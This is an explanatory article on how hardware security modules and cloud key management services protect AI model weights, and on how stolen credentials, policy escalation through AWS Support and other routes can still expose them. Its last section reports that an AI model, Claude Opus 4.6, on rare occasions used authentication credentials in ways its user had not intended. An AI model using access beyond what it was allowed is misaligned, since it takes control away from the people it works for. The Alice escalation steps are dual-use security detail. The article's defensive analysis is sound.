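# Hardware security modules as decryption oracles for AI model weights

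## How a hardware security module unlocks model weights

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores cryptographic keys and uses them internally on request. Cloud companies run many HSMs behind a key management service (KMS), a networked service that checks who is calling and whether the rules allow the call before it uses a key. AI developers can protect a trained model with the same equipment by encrypting the model's file, keeping a key needed to decrypt it inside an HSM, and letting their own servers request the use of that key whenever they need to run the model.

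The HSM is designed so that nobody can copy the key out of it. But the servers need the decrypted model, so the HSM has to decrypt on request for every caller that passes the checks, including an intruder who has stolen a server's login.

### Weights and checkpoints

A large AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines them as the parameters that represent "the strength of connection between different nodes in a neural network". Training adjusts the weights repeatedly. They stay fixed after training, and the model produces each answer by running a user's input through them, a process called inference. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, stored in one or more files, that a server must read before it can run the model.

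Checkpoints are large. *Kimi K3*, whose weights the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released publicly in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its model card. *Kimi K3's open weights are here* (iGeeksBlog, 2026) puts the full download at about 1.56 TB, a little over half a byte per parameter.

Model weights are also expensive to make. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) puts the cost of a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars in compute, data and engineering. A thief avoids nearly all of this cost. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only computing power for inference and the model's architecture, which is the layout of its calculations, to abuse them. RAND put the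 cost of inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word), and the thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

*CloakLM* (2026) points out that a competitor with stolen weights could fine-tune the model or sell access to it at negligible marginal cost. For many companies, the model is the whole product. Theft can also harm the public, because many of a model's safeguards are in its weights, and anyone who has the weights can remove those safeguards and distribute the modified model.

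### One file, two keys

Suppose a developer has a 1 TB checkpoint. The developer generates a random 256-bit data key and encrypts the whole checkpoint with it. A key management service (KMS) then encrypts, or "wraps", the data key under a root key that stays inside a hardware security module (HSM). Decrypting the data key is called unwrapping. The developer stores the wrapped data key next to the encrypted checkpoint and erases the unencrypted copy of the data key. Finally, the developer writes a policy that sets who may use the root key and under what conditions. The policy allows the inference service, the program that loads the checkpoint and answers users, to ask the KMS to unwrap data keys.

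Cloud companies recommend roughly this arrangement under the name envelope encryption, though their vocabulary varies. Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* uses the term "key encryption key" for the root key of the example. Google advises customers to keep each wrapped data key near the data it encrypts and to store the wrapping keys centrally. One root key can protect many data keys, so a company with thousands of encrypted files has only a few keys to guard in hardware and one place to audit and restrict access.

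The hierarchy can have another layer on top. Amazon Web Services (AWS) keeps idle root keys in ordinary durable storage, encrypted under a key that belongs to the HSMs, according to *Data protection in AWS Key Management Service*. A root key is readable only in an HSM's volatile memory, for the few milliseconds an operation takes.

One data key can encrypt a terabyte of weights, but the developer has to split the file into at least 15 pieces because AES-GCM, the cipher that most such systems use, can process at most 68.72 GB in a single encryption operation. *How AWS KMS and AWS Encryption SDK overcome symmetric encryption bounds* (Kampanakis, Campagna and Palmer of AWS, 2026) describes a software library that splits files into 4 KB frames by default, so it can encrypt up to 2⁴⁴ bytes, about 17.6 TB, under one key.

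Some formats still use many data keys. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends Safetensors, a widely used checkpoint format, to give every tensor (a block of weights) its own data key and store the wrapped keys in the file's header. This adds only about a quarter of a kilobyte per tensor, or 178 KB for a model with 32 billion parameters and 707 tensors. But one master key wraps all 707 data keys, so anyone who can use it can unwrap them all, and the problem is the same as with a single data key.

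### The load, step by step

Each time the inference service starts on a new server, it has to turn the encrypted file back into usable weights.

1. The service downloads the encrypted checkpoint and the wrapped data key from storage. Neither is any use alone; Zhu and colleagues consider a file of this kind safe to post on a public model hub.
2. The service sends the wrapped data key to the KMS and signs the request with its credential, meaning whatever a caller presents to prove its identity, such as an access key, a token or a certificate.
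3. The KMS verifies the credential and evaluates the policy. A policy can be short. An example in AWS's *Encryption context* lets one named role decrypt with a key, provided the request carries a matching label.
4. An HSM behind the KMS unwraps the data key with the root key.
5. The KMS returns the data key to the service as 32 readable bytes.
6. The service decrypts the checkpoint with the data key, either on the server's main processor or on the accelerator, the specialised chip that does the model's arithmetic.
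7. The readable weights sit in memory, where the service uses them for every answer until it shuts down.

For each wrapping, AWS generates a random 128-bit number N and derives a one-off key from the root key K, so the HSM never encrypts with K directly. The one-off key is Kd = HMAC-SHA256(K, ctx), where ctx combines N with a counter and some fixed constants. AWS then encrypts the data key under Kd with AES-GCM, which also produces a tag for detecting tampering. The wrapped key includes N and the tag. To unwrap it in step 4, the HSM recomputes Kd from K and N, checks the tag and decrypts. The requester's identity matters only in step 3 and plays no part in this calculation.

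The KMS is not involved after step 5. AWS's *Generate data keys* says that the service does not store, manage or track data keys, and that customers must look after them outside it. AWS advises customers to remove the readable data key from memory as soon as possible after use, but the HSM cannot enforce this.

Some services can encrypt the reply in step 5 so that only a particular, verified environment can read it. In CryptoTensors, by Zhu and colleagues, a remote key service checks the policy and then sends the master key itself, not just a data key, to the program that loads the model. That program then unwraps the data keys locally. The design assumes that the key service is trustworthy and does not cover how to protect it or how to distribute keys. In the example here, by contrast, the root key is non-exportable, meaning the HSM will use it but never output it in readable form.

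Step 7 looks like the weak point, and for now engineers have no practical way to avoid it, because inference needs the actual values of the weights. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, treats full decryption as a requirement for this reason. It describes homomorphic encryption, a family of techniques for computing on encrypted data, as too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference. Zhu and colleagues write that a model with about 100 million parameters needs several minutes for a single pass under such encryption. Kimi K3 has 28,000 times as many parameters.

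### Why the HSM does not decrypt the file itself

The services release a data key instead of sending the whole checkpoint through the HSM, largely because of scale. Keeping the data key inside would seem safer, but the manual page for AWS's *encrypt* command sets a maximum of 4,096 bytes per request for an ordinary symmetric key. A trillion-byte checkpoint would therefore need 244,140,625 requests, each carrying a piece of the file to the KMS and bringing the decrypted piece back.

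AWS also caps the rate of requests. The default limits in AWS's *Request quotas* range from 10,000 a second in most regions to 100,000 in the three largest, so loading the checkpoint once would take between 41 minutes and 6.8 hours if it used the account's entire quota. Customers who keep their root keys in their own cluster of HSMs get 1,800 requests a second, a limit that AWS will not raise, so a load would take them nearly 38 hours. Ten servers starting together would need ten times as many requests. Google accepts pieces of up to 64 KiB, which reduces the number of requests per load to about 15 million. Google says it has a size limit because it designed the service to manage the keys that wrap other keys.

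Local decryption is far quicker. Zhu and colleagues timed a tensor of about 300 MiB on an ordinary server processor, and the decryption itself took about 0.055 seconds, or about three minutes per terabyte. Copying data in memory took longer than the decryption, and the whole operation took 0.41 seconds per tensor, or about 22 minutes per terabyte. This was a proof of concept with obvious room for improvement.

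Sending all the weights through the HSM, instead of using a data key, would raise the number of requests a thief has to make from one to 244 million, and a security team would have a decent chance of noticing that many. It would not hide the weights, since the decrypted pieces would still come back to the server.

### The HSM as a decryption oracle

In cryptography, a decryption oracle is a system that decrypts what it is sent without revealing its key. Someone with access to one can read encrypted messages by submitting them, without ever knowing the key. A KMS is a decryption oracle by design, and its customers rely on credentials and policy to restrict it to the right callers.

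According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, a KMS changes the condition for decrypting a model from knowing the key to "having authorization in the KMS API policy". They count this as an advantage, and it often is, because a company can withdraw an authorisation but cannot take back a stolen key. But it also means that a thief who wants the checkpoint can target the authorisation instead, without opening the HSM or even knowing which model of HSM it is.

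This oracle is valuable to a thief because the 32-byte reply in step 5 unlocks a trillion bytes, a ratio of about 31 billion to one. The sample response in AWS's *GenerateDataKey* shows a key of this length as a string of 44 characters, short enough to copy by hand. The thief also needs the encrypted checkpoint, and moving a terabyte is slower and more conspicuous. But the encrypted copy may well have weaker protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that a developer can store encrypted weights with less security than the place where the service decrypts them, for example in ordinary cloud storage. That is sound as long as no thief obtains the data key.

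### What an attacker may hold

"Stolen keys" can refer to the root key, a data key, or permission to have keys unwrapped, and accounts tend not to distinguish them. To read the checkpoint with any of these, a thief also needs a copy of the encrypted file or access to one.

Theft of the root key, which HSMs exist to prevent, would do the most damage. The thief could use any computer to unwrap every data key the developer had ever wrapped under that key, with no policy check or log entry.

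A data key decrypts one checkpoint. It works offline and indefinitely, because the KMS does not track it. Once a thief has both the data key and the encrypted checkpoint, withdrawing the inference service's permission does not prevent decryption. Encrypting the checkpoint again under a new data key protects only the copies that the thief has not yet taken.

Permission to have keys unwrapped seems the least dangerous of the three, but a single successful request yields a data key, which the thief keeps even after the developer revokes the permission. A thief can get the permission by stealing the inference service's credential or by taking control of the service itself, in which case the request comes from the genuine program on the genuine server. The permission never exposes the root key, and the thief can use it only through the KMS, where the developer can log every request. An intruder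 who controls the running service may not need to make a request at all, because the service has already decrypted the weights into memory.

### Four views of where protection lies

On the hardware view, the HSM's boundary protects the weights, because a thief who cannot copy the root key must keep returning to a service the developer controls. On the identity view, the real perimeter is credentials and policy, since the HSM will unwrap a key for anyone who satisfies them. Advocates of verified code want the KMS to release a data key only to a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated environment whose memory the server's operator cannot read. The hardware must first produce a signed statement of the code running there, a process called attestation. On the egress view, someone may obtain readable weights anyway, so protection relies on the difficulty of moving them. RAND considers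 the size of frontier models an advantage for defenders because it makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent.

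## The case for the hardware boundary

If the root key never leaves the HSM, most ways of stealing a checkpoint give the thief only an encrypted file. To decrypt it, the thief has to go through a service that the developer can monitor and shut off.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) and six other security agencies from the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand give similar advice in *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024). It is meant for organisations that run other developers' AI models on their own premises or in a private cloud, especially where the threat is high. The agencies recommend encrypting model weights, outputs and logs in storage and keeping the keys in an HSM "for later on-demand decryption". For archived releases, they recommend keeping the keys in a vault or HSM away from the encrypted model, so that an intruder can't find both in one place. An HSM that decrypts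 on demand is a decryption oracle. The agencies rely on other measures, such as phishing-resistant login and two-person control over access to the weights, to limit who can request decryption.

RAND's 2024 report defines five security levels and includes key management as early as Level 2, which should stop most opportunistic attacks by professional hackers. This level requires encryption of at least 256 bits and a key management system that holds all keys, never in readable form. Using a decryption key must also require authentication, such as a password or a hardware token, so that a program that checks permissions is not the only protection. Level 2 does not require an HSM, and it does not cover attacks by insiders, which RAND calls one of the biggest risks at that level. Level 3 adds that devices storing encryption keys must not share a machine with less secure software or with other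 organisations. For Level 5, which addresses the top-priority operations of the most capable states, RAND recommends developing HSM-like devices with an interface specialised for machine learning. Nobody could reach Level 5 when the report was published.

NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA call it a best practice to manage cloud keys with a validated HSM-based service when the data is highly sensitive. They explain in *Use Secure Cloud Key Management Practices* (2024) that an HSM generates, stores and uses its keys in one place, which reduces the attack surface.

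In the blog post *HSMs Largely Protect Keys from Theft Rather Than Abuse*, the security engineer Ryan Hurst argues that HSMs do little against the misuse of keys, but he calls them essential for keys that must last for years, stay in use after the employees who manage them leave, and survive attempts at physical theft. His examples are the root key of a certificate authority (an organisation that vouches for the identity of websites) and the key to a cryptocurrency wallet. A model developer's root key resembles both. It wraps the data keys of all the developer's checkpoints for years while engineers join and leave, and one person who left with a copy could decrypt them all. Hurst notes that HSMs often become a bottleneck in busy systems, but with envelope encryption the HSM performs only one small operation each time a server loads the model.

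### Thefts that yield only ciphertext

A thief who takes a disk or a backup from the developer's data centre gets the encrypted checkpoint and the wrapped data key, but can't decrypt either without the root key, which was never stored with them. A machine that tried 10¹⁸ data keys a second would need about 2 × 10⁵¹ years on average to guess the right one. Burglars do get into data centres. RAND cites a 2007 news report of masked thieves who stormed one in Chicago, apparently not for the first time.

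Companies also expose cloud storage by mistake. RAND's examples include data on 123 million US households and 38 TB that Microsoft's AI researchers exposed, enough space for 24 copies of Kimi K3. For the developer with the 1 TB checkpoint, a mistake like this exposes only ciphertext, the data in its encrypted form, because permission to read a file and permission to unwrap its data key are separate. This protection depends on the developer encrypting the checkpoint before storing it. If the storage service had encrypted it with keys that the provider manages, the service would decrypt the file for anyone allowed to read it, so an open storage bucket would expose a readable checkpoint.

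Stealing the HSM itself gets a thief little further. NSA and CISA note that many HSMs have anti-tamper protections that make it extremely difficult to extract a non-exportable key. In AWS's design, a root key is readable only for the milliseconds an operation takes, so a machine without power holds no readable root keys. Traditional HSMs also stayed locked after a power failure until operators supplied PINs and physical tokens or smart cards, so a thief would have needed those too. Hurst writes that owners can now set HSMs to unlock automatically, and he counts this among the changes that have weakened the original guarantee. A developer worried about burglary should ask the provider whether its HSMs unlock automatically.

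The boundary also protects the keys from people who work near the device. According to Hurst, HSM designers wanted to stop ordinary IT staff, outsiders with access to the building and anyone running code on a connected machine from taking them. A rogue administrator of the inference servers might get the HSM to use the root key, but cannot take the key with them when they leave.

How well this protects against the cloud company's staff and other customers depends on how the HSM is set up. NSA and CISA warn that when customers share an HSM, only the provider's software separates them, and an attacker who found a flaw in it could sign up as a customer and reach someone else's data. Some providers partition the device to give each customer separate administrators and policies, but one customer might still read another's memory through a side channel, a leak through a physical effect such as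 timing. A dedicated HSM removes both risks, but the customer needs the expertise to run it.

If the root key has no copies outside the HSM, the developer can also delete it to make every checkpoint it protects unreadable, including forgotten backups and other copies the developer cannot find, as long as nobody has kept an unwrapped data key. This technique, called cryptographic erasure, can be slow because cloud companies often guarantee that a deleted key has been destroyed only after several months.

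### What the thief has to do instead

If the root key were an ordinary file on the inference server, a thief who copied it could unwrap data keys offline without being detected. Attackers who obtained a Microsoft signing key, a case RAND cites, could similarly forge login tokens.

If the root key is non-exportable, the thief has to be online to use it, with a network path to the HSM or the KMS in front of it and a credential that the policy accepts. Each request can leave a log entry. The thief loses access when the developer withdraws the permission or disables the root key, and a disabled key becomes unusable almost at once, according to AWS's *Enable and disable keys*.

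The difference between stealing the root key and stealing the inference service's credential grows with time. Suppose a developer has twenty checkpoints under one root key, each with its own data key, and adds another every month. A thief with a copy of the root key can open all twenty and each new one until the developer finds out and replaces the key. A thief with the credential may also open all twenty if the policy lets the service unwrap every data key, but this takes twenty requests, and the thief cannot open checkpoints encrypted after the developer withdraws the credential.

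The log is probably more useful for working out what was stolen than for detecting a theft. NSA and CISA advise customers to audit periodically where, how and by whom their keys are used, but the inference service unwraps the same data key whenever a server starts, so a thief's request looks much like a routine one. After a theft, the developer has some reason to think a checkpoint is safe if the log shows no unexplained request for its data key. The log offers no such evidence if the root key itself was stolen, because the thief can then unwrap data keys outside the module.

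### Where revocation stops working

None of this protects a data key once the KMS has handed it over.

AWS describes the effect on its own virtual disks in *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys*. When a customer attaches an encrypted disk to a virtual server, AWS uses the root key to unwrap the disk's data key, and the server's hardware keeps that data key while the disk stays attached. If the customer then makes the root key unusable, the server can still read and write to the disk, but if the customer detaches the disk, trying to attach it again fails.

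If a developer disabled the root key in an emergency, inference servers that had already loaded the model would keep answering users, but new or restarted servers would fail to load it. A thief who had saved the data key could still decrypt a copied checkpoint, because that does not involve the KMS. Disabling the root key would stop the thief from unwrapping any more data keys, which may be worth the outage.

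Rotating the root key, which means replacing its secret material while keeping its name, does not help either. AWS warns that rotation leaves the data keys and the encrypted data unchanged and will not mitigate the loss of a data key. AWS also keeps every earlier version of the material so that it can still unwrap old data keys. In its guidance on the scope of rotation, AWS advises customers not to rotate unless a regulation or contract requires it. This is consistent with the hardware view, because rotation limits the damage from a copied root key and the HSM is there to prevent the copying.

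### Cleaning up after each kind of loss

The table sets out the damage for the developer with twenty checkpoints of 1 TB each.

| What the thief took | What the thief can open | What the developer must re-encrypt |
|---|---|---|
| A credential, with no unexplained requests in the log | Nothing so far | Nothing, after replacing the credential |
| A credential, with unexplained unwrap requests in the log | Each checkpoint whose data key the thief unwrapped | Those checkpoints |
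| One data key | One checkpoint, in every copy | That checkpoint and all its backups |
| The root key | All twenty, and any the developer adds later | All 20 TB, with new data keys under a new root key |

The middle column assumes that the thief also has the encrypted files.

A stolen credential is in theory the easiest loss to repair, but it usually belongs to the inference service, which routinely unwraps the data key for legitimate use. The developer can therefore identify the thief's requests only if the log contains some distinguishing detail, such as an unfamiliar network address. Without that detail, it is prudent to assume that the thief has the data key.

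If a data key is stolen, the developer has to encrypt the data again under a new one, according to an answer to *will master key in kms gets rotated* on AWS re:Post, a support forum. The work involved depends on the size of the file. AWS says that changing an object's key in its S3 storage service requires reading and rewriting the whole object. The developer must then delete every copy of the old version, because the stolen key still decrypts it.

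If a root key is stolen, having the KMS unwrap the twenty data keys and wrap them again under a new root key does not fully protect the checkpoints. This takes only forty small operations and avoids moving terabytes of data, but it leaves the data keys unchanged. The old wrapped keys were stored beside the checkpoints, and anyone who copied one can unwrap it with the stolen root key and decrypt its checkpoint. The payment-card industry's rules for systems that protect PINs, as reproduced in Securitm's *PIN Security Requirements*, require a company that confirms a key compromise to replace that key and every key encrypted under it within the shortest feasible time.

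Replacing the data keys means re-encrypting all 20 TB. At the CryptoTensors prototype's speed of about 22 minutes per terabyte, one server would need a little over seven hours to decrypt everything and probably about as long to encrypt it again. That is tolerable, and finding every backup is likely to take longer. Meanwhile, the developer has to keep the old root key enabled because the KMS needs it to unwrap the old data keys. AWS's *Rotate keys manually* has the same advice for any customer who changes root keys. Keeping the old key enabled doesn't reduce security, since a thief who has the key itself no longer needs the KMS.

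All this assumes that a root key can get out. A guide on AWS Community calls the compromise of a KMS key very difficult but not impossible. Cloud companies let customers create a root key on their own premises and import it, as NSA and CISA explain, so another copy may exist outside the HSM from the start. An attacker who obtained that copy would not need to attack the HSM. A flaw in the HSM's own interface could also expose the key. The hardware argument is strongest for a key that the HSM generated itself.

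### What FIPS 140-3 validation tests

Many buyers judge an HSM by FIPS 140-3, a US government standard that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published as *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019). Independent accredited laboratories test each product, and NIST runs the validation programme with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. The eleven areas tested include physical security, operator authentication, software integrity and the handling of keys from creation to destruction. The main addition since the previous version, FIPS 140-2, covers non-invasive attacks, in which someone learns about a key without opening the device, for example by measuring its power consumption.

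The standard has four levels, and a certificate means little unless you know its level. Level 1 requires approved algorithms but no physical protection, according to SecureW2's *FIPS 140-3 Explained*, so an ordinary software library can pass. Level 2 requires that tampering leave visible evidence and that operators authenticate themselves in a role, such as administrator. Level 3 requires the product to resist tampering and each operator to prove an individual identity. At Level 4, the highest, operators must prove their identity in more than one way, according to Corsec's *FIPS 140-3*.

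A certificate's age also matters, because NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* set September 2026 as the date for moving all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to a historical list. NIST still supports using those products in existing systems, so the move does not by itself make an older HSM unsafe.

The levels date from a 1994 version of the standard, which was written for data ranging from low-value administrative records to million-dollar transfers and information that protects lives, and for locations ranging from guarded facilities to completely unprotected ones. According to NIST, a security system aims to make any attack cost more than the attacker could gain from it. When model weights cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce, an attacker can justify spending a great deal to steal them.

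NIST writes that conformance "is not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure" and makes the operator responsible for judging whether the protection is enough. None of the eleven areas covers whether an authorised request is legitimate. The Level 3 authentication tests establish who is operating the HSM. For the developer's checkpoint, that is the KMS, which checks the customer's credential and policy itself before passing on a request. If a thief presents the inference service's credential, the KMS accepts it and the HSM unwraps the data key, which is the behaviour the laboratory confirmed.

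## The case that identity is the real perimeter

On the identity view, the developer's real perimeter is the credentials and rules that determine who can request a data key, and the hardware mainly makes stealing a login the easiest way in.

Ryan Hurst calls HSMs essential for long-lived keys, but on his blog, Unmitigated Risk, he explains why they do so little to prevent misuse. Breaking into a server doesn't expose the key in the HSM, but the code on that server still has to prove that it may use the key, usually with a credential or shared secret stored on the server. Companies often put the secret there through an automated build system or in the disk image that new machines start from, and they seldom change it.

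An attacker who can run code on the server can use every key that the secret opens. The secret usually sits in a file or an environment variable (a setting that the operating system passes to programs), and anyone who copies it can use it later from any machine with a network path to the HSM. Hurst adds that secrets kept in a dedicated vault are only as safe as the vault.

Secrets of this kind often leak. RAND cites findings that 5.5 of every 1,000 code submissions to GitHub, a code-hosting site, contain unprotected secrets, and that public Python packages included dozens of AWS administrator keys. Phishing tools that defeat ordinary two-step login reportedly rent for $400 a month. These figures are not specific to HSM credentials, but there is little reason to expect companies to protect those better.

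Hurst also criticises the devices themselves. Most HSMs can be divided only into "slots", which act as virtual HSMs inside the physical one. Each extra slot adds work for operators, so customers often share one among many workloads. The HSM does not distinguish between workloads, and Hurst considers its logs too sparse for monitoring key use.

*HSM and TPM Failures in Cloud* (Shaikh and Fernandes e Fizardo, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a survey of cloud incidents, in which attackers exploited badly scoped permissions and leaked credentials rather than the secure chips. The survey is weak evidence. It gives neither the provider nor a source for its opening example, an extraction of keys from a cloud HSM in 2023. Its better-documented cases show what intruders with stolen cloud credentials might have been able to decrypt, but none shows a thief using an HSM to decrypt anything.

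### How a KMS decides a decrypt request

A cloud KMS answers part of Hurst's criticism because it can give each service its own identity and each key its own rules. According to AWS's *KMS key access and permissions*, nobody may use a key unless a rule explicitly allows it and no rule denies it.

When the inference service asks for the checkpoint's data key, the KMS first uses the credential to establish which identity is calling. It then evaluates four kinds of rules together, as AWS explains in its troubleshooting guide:

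1. The key policy is attached to the root key and is the main control on its use.
2. Identity policies are attached to the user or role that makes the request. A role is a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on temporarily.
3. Grants allow one identity to perform particular operations with a key, sometimes under constraints.
4. Optional restrictions can come from the customer's wider organisation or from the network endpoint that carries the request. They allow everything by default and can only take permissions away.

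A single explicit denial is enough for the KMS to refuse, and so is the lack of any rule that allows the request.

In one AWS example, an engineer uses a key that belongs to another account. The key policy allows the engineer's account to use the key, an identity policy in that account passes the permission to a role called Engineering, and the role's settings let the engineer take it on. The engineer's name appears only in the role's settings. A developer therefore can't tell from the key policy alone who can unwrap a checkpoint's data key. The full list includes everyone who can take on a permitted role and, in effect, everyone who can edit either policy or the role's settings.

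Policies can also carry conditions. The most useful one for model weights is probably a condition on the encryption context, which is non-secret data that the caller attaches when wrapping a data key and must supply again to unwrap it. AWS binds this context to the ciphertext cryptographically. Suppose the developer with twenty checkpoints wraps each data key with a label such as "model=7", and allows the service that runs model 7 to decrypt only under that label. A thief with this service's credential could then unwrap the key for model 7 but not the keys for the other nineteen. If the thief submitted the wrapped key for model 8 with the label "model=8", the policy would block the request. If the thief labeled it "model=7", the policy would allow the request but decryption would fail, because the wrapped key is bound to "model=8".

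The label is not secret. It appears in readable form in AWS's logs, and AWS suggests storing enough of it beside the encrypted data to reconstruct it later, so a thief who has the file probably has the label too.

None of these rules concerns the program that makes the call. The KMS can verify that a request carries the inference service's credential, but not whether the request came from the genuine service, a modified copy or a thief's script. It also cannot detect whether the genuine service is acting for someone who has no permission of their own. Attestation, which the verified-code view relies on, would add evidence about the code.

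### An administrator whom the key policy shuts out

A key policy can exclude even other administrators of the same cloud account. Wittig (2024), in *KMS Key Policy Privilege Escalation*, describes how an excluded administrator could gain access anyway. In his example, Bob creates a root key with a policy that makes his own user its only administrator. His colleague Alice has full administrative rights over the AWS account but none over the key.

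1. Alice deletes Bob's user, which leaves the key without an administrator.
2. She changes the account's contact number to her own mobile.
3. She tells AWS Support that the key has become inaccessible by mistake, and asks for a reset of its policy.
4. AWS confirms that no administrator can reach the key, asks her to create a new user called "recovery", and gives her a one-time password.
5. A few hours later, AWS phones the number on the account. Alice answers and confirms the request.
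6. AWS makes "recovery" an administrator of the key, and Alice creates credentials for that user.

Alice then schedules the key for deletion. A thief who wanted model weights could instead use the key to decrypt them. Bob's policy let the key's administrator rewrite the policy, so a new administrator with the same rights could add permission to decrypt.

AWS documents this kind of recovery in *Default key policy*, which warns that a customer who gives only one user access to a key and then deletes that user must contact AWS Support to regain access. An answer to the AWS re:Post question *Unable to delete the KMS Customer managed keys* lists much the same steps, including the new user and the one-time code by phone. Without some route of this sort, a single mistaken deletion could make every checkpoint under the key permanently unreadable. Wittig nevertheless thinks AWS should never reset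 a key policy.

For this method to work, Alice needs a paid support plan and permission to delete every administrator the policy names, change the contact details, open a support case and create new credentials. Bob will also notice that his user has been deleted. Wittig suggests an organisation-wide rule that restricts changes to the contact details. He also suggests leaving access entirely to identity policies, but then an administrator like Alice could use the key directly. A developer might do better to keep the root key in a separate account with very few administrators, because Alice needs her rights in the account that owns the key.

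RAND's interviewees said that even in well-defended organisations, certain people in operations or legal departments may have "break glass" access to all the relevant encryption keys for emergencies or compliance. RAND is particularly concerned about this access because it bypasses many other defences, and some of the people who have it are not technically minded and may be easier to attack.

### A stolen credential and a compromised workload

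An attacker who steals the inference service's credential has the same permission as one who controls the service itself, but the same defences don't work against both.

A thief with the credential calls the KMS from another machine, such as a rented server, so the request has a valid identity but comes from the wrong address.

A compromised workload is the genuine service on a genuine server, running an attacker's instructions alongside its own. A flaw in a software library or a malicious change by an employee could cause this. The workload's requests come from the right place with the right identity, and it already has permission to read the encrypted file. Because the readable weights are already in memory, the attacker may not even need to make a request.

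An attacker can also move from one position to the other. The intruder in Hurst's argument runs code on a server, copies its credential and leaves. Leaving makes the intruder less likely to be found on the server, but every later request comes from an unfamiliar place. If a control ties the credential to the server's network, the intruder has to stay to use it.

### Controls on credentials

Hurst recommends replacing credentials automatically, so that a stolen one soon stops working. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud identities among its controls. A credential that lasts an hour will have expired by the time someone finds it in an old backup. But a thief who takes one at a random moment has 30 minutes on average to use it, more than enough for a single unwrap request, and the data key that the request returns never expires.

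The time limit may be a bigger obstacle to downloading the encrypted file, if the thief uses the same credential for that. Copying 1 TB in 30 minutes takes a steady 4.4 gigabits per second, which is manageable between cloud servers but not over most office connections. Short lifetimes give almost no protection against a compromised workload, because the service keeps renewing its credential and the attacker can use each new one.

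Tying credentials to a network gives more protection against theft. Anthropic rejects operations on sensitive resources from outside approved network locations, even with valid credentials, aiming to make stolen tokens useless on an attacker's own machines. A thief then also needs a foothold inside the approved network. Anthropic isolates its environments from one another, which makes a foothold in a less sensitive one less useful. But a compromised workload passes the network check because it is already in an approved location.

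Anthropic adds two further controls for employees. Only devices that the company manages and has approved can log in to systems containing weights, and staff log in with hardware security keys, physical tokens that don't work on a fake login page. RAND asks for such tokens from Level 2, with a fresh authentication for every sensitive interaction or whenever about a minute has passed since the last one. These measures make it much harder to steal an employee's login by phishing, but they don't work for inference servers, which start with nobody there to use a token.

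Least privilege, the principle that each identity gets only the permissions it needs, reduces the damage both attackers can do but doesn't stop them. If the policy includes the encryption context, a stolen credential for model 7 can decrypt only model 7, and a compromised server that runs model 7 can't unwrap the other nineteen data keys. Sharing one role among all the inference services would remove this protection, much as sharing an HSM slot would.

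Rate limits are the weakest of these controls, because a thief needs only one unwrap. A cap low enough to stop the thief would also stop the service from loading its model. According to Hurst, some cryptocurrency companies enforce stricter limits inside the HSM by running their own code on it. That code can require a quorum, restrict the time of day or limit the rate of requests before it uses a key. These limits suit a wallet that signs occasional large transactions, but inference servers restart at all hours, so the developer can't easily forbid requests at night or convene a quorum each time.

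### Who may copy the weights

People are easier to restrict than servers. At Level 3, which should withstand criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees, RAND allows at most 20 people to copy the weights. Up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 100 may run arbitrary code on them in an environment that limits the code's output. Everyone has to renew their permissions periodically, and no third-party service has access to the weights.

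Several people, including a key executive such as the chief information security officer, must separately approve each copy of the full weights, for example one made to set up a new data centre. This is partly meant to leave fewer accounts worth stealing, since RAND expects outside attackers to pose as insiders. RAND developed its benchmarks in consultation with experts and presents them as a rough guide, not a standard, so the number 20 is approximate.

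RAND also requires at least two people to approve any update to sensitive code, with no way to force a change through. This is the only form of two-person approval that addresses a compromised workload, because it makes it harder for a single employee to turn the genuine service into a malicious one. It does not protect against an outsider who exploits a flaw the reviewers missed.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* (May 2025) included two-party authorisation for access to weights among more than 100 security controls. ASL-3, or AI Safety Level 3, is the company's tier of stronger safeguards for its more dangerous models. The February 2026 Risk Report says that a second employee must approve requests for access to weights and other sensitive resources, and a footnote marks a redaction. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), two-party approval was still among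 the ten controls that Anthropic listed in August, but the company had redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the approval rule has exceptions. Anthropic's published rule is also less demanding than RAND's rule for full copies, which requires an executive among the approvers.

It is also unclear whom the rule is meant to stop. Anthropic does not claim that ASL-3 protects against "sophisticated insiders", and the February report includes in that group anyone who has standing access to the systems that handle weights or can get temporary access on request. That seems to cover most of the people whose requests a second employee would approve. The rule may still deter them, but Anthropic's claim rests on the easier case of an outsider who has taken over one employee's account.

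An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets the company's security standards, placed internal employees in scope and excluded only sophisticated or state-compromised insiders. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes this text to argue that the company probably falls short of the policy.

### What an audit log records

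A cloud KMS keeps a better log than the HSMs that Hurst criticises. The sample entry in AWS's *Decrypt* gives the caller's identity and access key, the time, the region, the source address, the root key and the encryption context. AWS also logs calls that its own services make on a customer's behalf, for example when a storage service decrypts a file for a user.

The log entry leaves out the caller's ciphertext and the returned plaintext. Logging the plaintext would expose data keys to anyone who could read the log. But without the ciphertext, the entry for an unwrap under a shared root key identifies the checkpoint only if the encryption context does. A developer who leaves the context empty and then suffers a theft may have to assume that the thief opened all twenty checkpoints. Labeling each checkpoint in the context takes almost no effort and can reduce that number to one.

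The log also doesn't record why a call was made or which program made it. This matters more as employees hand work to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with their users' permissions. Anthropic's February report says that on very rare occasions Claude Opus 4.6 used authentication credentials in ways its user had not intended. If an agent calls a KMS with an employee's credential, the log records the employee's identity.

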